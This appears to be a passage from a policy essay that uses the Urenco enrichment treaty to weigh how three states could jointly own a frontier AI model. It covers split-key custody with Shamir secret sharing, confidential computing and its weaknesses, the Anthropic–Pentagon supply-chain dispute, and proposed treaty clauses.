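Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI, and Hatz collects their objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and progress is fast and unpredictable. Governments also don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

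AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the case most directly, and three of its arguments are relevant to Urenco.

The first difference is that AI is general-purpose, which makes Article VI of the Almelo treaty hard to copy. Article VI could single out one forbidden use, nuclear explosives, but a committee in charge of a general model would need a long list, and its members would disagree about many of the entries. Britain's request for submarine fuel shows how much trouble even a short list can cause.

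The article also argues that AI has no scarce input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. This contrast is less convincing, because natural uranium is not especially rare, and enriched uranium is scarce because few countries can enrich it. Almelo protected a manufacturing skill, as chip controls do, and that skill also leaked. The article's claim that export controls only buy time is a fair description of what Urenco's secrecy achieved against Pakistan. The argument is stronger for model weights and training methods, which people can copy without a factory.

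Finally, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can work with fixed numbers, such as 20 per cent enrichment or 25 kilograms for a bomb. AI has no such physical threshold. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, with the figure expected to change as methods improve.

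AI Frontiers favors building on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies may well be better for most everyday uses of AI, but they do not own or operate anything, so they offer little help to governments that want to build a model together.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without being close. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for deterrence and arms control. It also offers warnings, such as the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union saw that plan as a way to preserve the American lead. The history also shows that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. On this view, it is useful even to find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

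Others still hope to borrow methods and institutions from nuclear control. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a body like the IAEA that would use features built into chips to certify compliance, and would audit disputed cases. Under this proposal, member states, not the body itself, would have to impose any export controls as punishment.

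These replies work better for inspection than for joint ownership, which is what the Urenco model would add. An IAEA for AI would monitor other people's projects, whereas the Almelo governments run a project together and can learn what it is doing through the company as well as through inspectors. But they can't use this arrangement to learn about a rival's project.

### Decades and months

The Almelo governments had time, with seven years between the treaty and the first commercial plants. They later spent almost three years bringing France into ETC, during which the centrifuge remained much the same kind of machine.

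Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year, from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they caution that the figures are rough. At that rate, costs would rise about tenfold during a negotiation as long as the French one. They would rise by nearly 80 per cent during the eight months that a government can be made to wait under Article III before using new research.

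Bostrom thinks that if AI advances very quickly, no arrangement that relies entirely on ordinary regulation will keep up. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which needs commanders who can use their judgement. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company or having a dedicated task force meet its managers regularly. The Joint Committee has met only a few times a year. A committee for AI would have to sit almost continuously or give the company's managers much more freedom than Urenco's managers have over exports.

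The speed of AI progress also changes how long a secret is worth keeping. Khan's designs from the 1970s were still useful to Libya and Iran many years later, because a bomb still needed the same amount of uranium. A stolen AI model would lose much of its commercial value as better ones appeared, but if it could help somebody make a biological weapon, it could still do so ten years later. A committee could therefore relax its rules on old models only after checking what they can do.

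## Dividing custody of an AI model among three host states

Suppose three states, A, B and C, jointly own a frontier AI model. They could sign a treaty like Almelo and vote on every important step, but voting would not stop someone from copying the model's weights. Where they keep the weights, and on what machines, therefore matters at least as much as how they vote.

### Four ways to hold the weights

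The partners could choose among four arrangements:

- Full copies: each state has a complete working copy in its own data centre.
- Single site: A hosts the only copy, while B and C share the cost and use the model remotely.
- Sealed equipment: each state has machines that run the model without letting the host read the weights. A joint company builds the machines and holds the keys, much as ETC keeps the designs of its centrifuges.
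- Split key: each state stores an encrypted copy of the weights and one share of the key. Nobody can decrypt the weights until enough states contribute their shares.

All four probably start from a single site. Abecassis and colleagues point out that training requires massive, concentrated computing power, whereas the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country. The partners would therefore tend to train the model in one place and run it in three. Unless the training machines are secure, the state that hosts them could copy the weights before the partners divide custody.

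Forethought proposes a split key for its nine-country project, if it proves technically feasible. Each founder would hold a part, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Like the plan's shutdown switches, the split key would guard against an American takeover. With one equal share each, any six founders could decrypt the weights, even without the United States. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could legally block the deployment of a model that the other founders were technically able to decrypt.

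### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, while one point does not. Take the number 5 as the secret key and hide it in the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The 3 is a random choice. State A receives f(1) = 8, B receives f(2) = 11 and C receives f(3) = 14. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

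If A and B combine their shares, they see that the line rises by 3 between x = 1 and x = 2, so they subtract 3 from 8 and get 5, the value at x = 0. A and C see a rise of 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, which is also 3 per step, and get 5 in the same way. B and C go back two steps from 11, subtracting 6, and get 5 as well.

A learns nothing about the secret from its share of 8 alone, because every number from 0 to 16 fits that share equally well. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8. A real key is a number of up to 78 digits, so guessing it is hopeless. The partners would encrypt the huge file of weights with that key and split only the key.

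To require all three shares, the partners replace the line with a curve, such as f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (modulo 17). The shares are then 10, 2 and 15, and the three states recover the secret by computing 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Any two of these shares are still consistent with all 17 possible secrets.

The choice between the two rules depends on what the partners fear more. Suppose each state has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share, a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each share, and these events are independent.

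| Rule | Partners can no longer decrypt | Thief can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| One state holds the whole key | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Two of three | 0.7 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Three of three | 14.3 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

A three-of-three rule matches Almelo's unanimity and protects very well against theft. But the model becomes unusable if one state carelessly loses its share of the key, or withholds it over an unrelated dispute. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two states can still decrypt the model in either case, but any two can also do so without telling the third. The partners could leave a spare share with a court or a bank in case of accidents, but that custodian could then take the place of a state that had refused.

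### Protecting a model while it runs

Splitting the key protects the weights in storage. But *AI Security Priorities* explains that chips need decrypted weights to run the model. Protection then depends on the hardware and on whoever controls the building.

The main existing defence is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data and programs in an isolated area that the machine's operator can't read. Combined with a split key, it could work like this:

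1. The machines in A load the approved software and produce a signed report of what they have loaded. This step is called remote attestation.
2. B and C check the report from a distance.
3. If they are satisfied, they send their shares through an encrypted channel straight into the isolated area.
4. The hardware rebuilds the key there, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. When the session ends, the hardware erases both the key and the decrypted weights.

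The partners can make the permission expire, so that the machines need new key shares every month. An approval by Urenco's Joint Committee stands until all three governments cancel it, but with monthly renewal under a three-of-three rule, any one government could later withdraw its consent by declining to renew.

Speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with and without the protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The protection reduced the speed of running a model by about 1 to 3 per cent if they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent if they did not. It reduced training speed by 10 to 13 per cent. They did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

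Physical attacks on protected servers are a problem for a plan in which the host may be the attacker. In 2025 a team at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers with cheap equipment and limited physical access. *TEE.fail* (2025), the chip maker Intel's response to a similar American finding, repeats that such physical attacks are "out of scope" for its product. A host state would have more access than the Leuven team, because it would keep the servers in its own building and have its own laboratories and as much time as it likes.

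*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that confidential computing depends on trust in the chip makers and cloud companies that jointly provide it. In today's systems, the hardware vendor controls the keys by default, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Three governments that bought American chips would therefore rely on an American company to tell them honestly what each machine was running.

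*AI Security Priorities* proposes a stronger device, a "secure weight module". It would hold the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant box, with no operating system and only a few permitted commands. The hardware industry estimates that developing resistance to attack by a state would take 18 months to four years, and the complete device is probably several years from production. Even with such a device, a customer could collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more radical option, building the weights permanently into a chip. That would come closest to a sealed centrifuge, but an improved model would need new chips.

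The partners could also split the model itself, with each state running a third of its layers. No state would hold all the weights, and any of them could stop the model, just as either of two countries could stop an enrichment cascade split between them. Generating each word would require sending data across a border three times. At 10 milliseconds a crossing, a thousand-word answer would take 30 seconds longer.

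Training across distant sites is less mature. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect further trained an existing model on computers around the world, but the model had 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. Keeping such training confidential would be harder still. Asad and Grunseid traced all the overhead of protected training to encrypted traffic between chips, and their chips were all in one server.

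### Five tests

Urenco's history suggests five events the partners should plan for. The table lists closure and seizure of a site separately because they have different effects.

| Event | Full copies | Single site in A | Sealed equipment | Split key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insider copies the weights | Three places to steal from | One place, guarded by A alone | Hard, except for the company's engineers | Useless from storage, possible while running |
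| A host wants defence use | Any state can go ahead | A can go ahead, B and C need A | Only what the machines allow | Partners can withhold shares |
| A host closes its site | The others carry on | Everything stops | The others carry on | The others carry on, unless the rule is three of three |
| A host seizes its site | It already had the model | A has everything | Depends on the seals | Depends on the hardware if the model is running |
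| A state withdraws | It keeps its copy | An investor leaves empty-handed, A keeps the model | It should return the machines | The others need a new key |
| Partners disagree on an export | Any state can export | A can export | The company can refuse | The key rule decides |

The best argument against giving each state a full copy is the risk of theft by an insider at a contractor, as Khan was. If each site has a 5 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across three sites is about 14 per cent, and one is enough to expose the whole model. Keeping the model at a single site in A lowers that risk, but B and C then have to rely on A's vetting, as Britain and West Germany relied on the Netherlands.

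The other two arrangements reduce the number of people who could copy usable weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that many people end up with access to a model's weights because so many teams help to build it. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, only while they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. Neither a sealed machine nor a split key protects what these people know about training methods.

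### When a host wants the model for defence

The submarine fuel Britain requested is a different product from reactor fuel, and instruments can measure the difference. A state that wants to use a general AI model for defence may need no new product, because it can use the same weights to schedule hospital staff or plan an air raid. If each state held a full copy of the weights, its partners might never find out about the military use. Splitting the key among the states would let the partners refuse their shares, but only if they knew the purpose beforehand or could inspect records of use afterwards.

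A dispute in the United States shows how a government may react to such a refusal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views.

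On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

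The courts have disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, and her ruling is still in effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

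The dispute concerns American procurement law, and its outcome would not bind the partners in a treaty, but any host could borrow the government's argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the most general version. It comes from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in the Washington case, and argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A state with a share of the key has that ability. If A's armed forces came to depend on the joint model, A's generals would have good reason to want a copy that needed no other state's share.

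B and C would be in a stronger legal position than Anthropic, because A would have accepted their veto in a treaty. Henderson's distinction between open restrictions and sabotage also applies here. If the partners write down the forbidden uses and promise not to cut off permitted ones without notice, they remove much of the military objection. Some of it would remain, because a veto must be able to interrupt some uses to have any value.

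### Closure, seizure and withdrawal

If one host closed its site, as some German politicians wanted to do at Gronau, full copies or sealed equipment would limit the disruption most, because two sites would remain. With a split key, the other two states would still have their own encrypted copies and could continue if any two of the three key shares were enough to decrypt the model. If all three shares were required, one host's domestic decision could shut the model down for everyone.

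Seizure is harder to guard against. A host with a full copy of the model does not need to seize anything. If the key is split and a host seizes its site while the machines are off, it gets only an encrypted file and the key share it already held. If the machines are running, they contain the decrypted weights, and the host can try the physical attacks that Intel does not promise to stop.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests memory that detects tampering and wipes itself, and enclosures that react when somebody tries to open them. Adapting these to AI chips may take substantial work. They would suit a model better than a centrifuge plant, because the partners could wipe a model and restore it from an encrypted copy elsewhere, whereas destroying thousands of centrifuges to keep them from a host would be a huge loss. The model should be wiped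 automatically, because a government that seizes a data centre will probably cut its communications first.

A state's treaty promises may survive its withdrawal, as they do under Almelo, but what it can do afterwards depends on what it still holds. No state can prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. If the key is split so that any two shares can decrypt the weights, the remaining states can decrypt them, encrypt them again under a new key and issue new shares. But the old shares can still decrypt the old encrypted file. If C leaves this year and B leaves in five years, the two could together decrypt the version that existed when C left. Under a three-of-three rule, the partners have to change the key before the departing state leaves, while they can still get its share.

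### Disagreement over an export

Suppose A and B want to send the weights to a friendly government and C objects. If each state holds a full copy, C has a treaty right but no way to enforce it. With a three-of-three key, A and B can't decrypt the weights for export without C. In 1978 the CIA expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil with enriched uranium over Dutch objections if they had to. A three-of-three key would make a similar threat by A and B to proceed without C much less believable.

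A two-of-three rule would let A and B export the weights even if the treaty forbade it. The partners might want to require two votes to run the model and three to export it, but splitting the key can't enforce this by itself. Anyone who can decrypt the weights to run the model can also decrypt them to export it. The joint company could get around this by building an additional secret into its machines. Two states could then run the model on approved machines but could not decrypt the file anywhere else. The company would need all three shares to set up a new machine abroad. This arrangement would be only as secure as the machines' seals.

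This combination of sealed machines and a split key seems the best option for three states that roughly trust one another. Today's hardware could support a version that protects the model from thieves and contractors, but not from a determined host state.

### Clauses for an agreement

A treaty for such a project would need several clauses that the Treaty of Almelo lacks or leaves vague.

1. Custody. The treaty should state who holds each share, how many shares each act requires, and which machines may receive them. The technical threshold should match the voting rule. Forethought's draft treaty mentions neither the split key nor withdrawal, although the rest of its plan relies on the key.
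2. Permitted uses. Almelo bans one military use and leaves the others to interpretation. An AI treaty should list the uses that are open to every partner, those that need a vote and those it forbids, and should deal with national defence by name. No reservation should count unless the partners publish it with the treaty, so that nobody has to search for one fifty years later.
3. Expiry. Each approval should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the partners renew it. They should examine the model again whenever further training has changed it.
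4. Interruptions. A state should give notice, say 30 days, before it withholds its share from a permitted use. For emergencies, any one state should be able to pause the model for a short fixed time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who imagines a project run by the US government, would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause.
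5. Staff and contractors. Annex II of the Almelo treaty deals mainly with governments' duties to one another. An AI treaty should also give every employee, including a contractor's, a direct way to warn the joint committee. It should require repeated vetting, which *AI Security Priorities* recommends in place of a single check at hiring. The same paper mentions the American practice of stationing at least two government inspectors full-time at each nuclear power station. The partners could do this at each other's data centres.
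6. Seizure. The host should agree in advance that the machines may wipe themselves if anybody tampers with them, and that it has no claim to compensation. The other states should be free to stop all services to a host that takes control of its site.
7. Withdrawal. Almelo tells the governments to negotiate the consequences of a departure after a partner has given notice. An AI treaty should settle them beforehand. The partners would change the key during the notice period, and the departing state would surrender its machines and let inspectors watch it destroy its share and its encrypted copy.
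8. Descendants of the model. A state could train a new model on the joint model's answers and claim that it had exported nothing. The treaty should therefore extend its rules to modified versions and close imitations, and say how the partners will decide whether a model is one.
9. Deadlock. Almelo sets no deadline for a vote, and any government can block arbitration by citing security. Each type of decision should have a deadline and a stated result if the partners miss it. For an export of weights that result should be refusal. For a proposal to tighten security after a suspected theft, it should be that the new measures take effect until the partners agree on something else. Arbitrators with security clearances could hear disputes in private, which would leave a government less excuse to block them.
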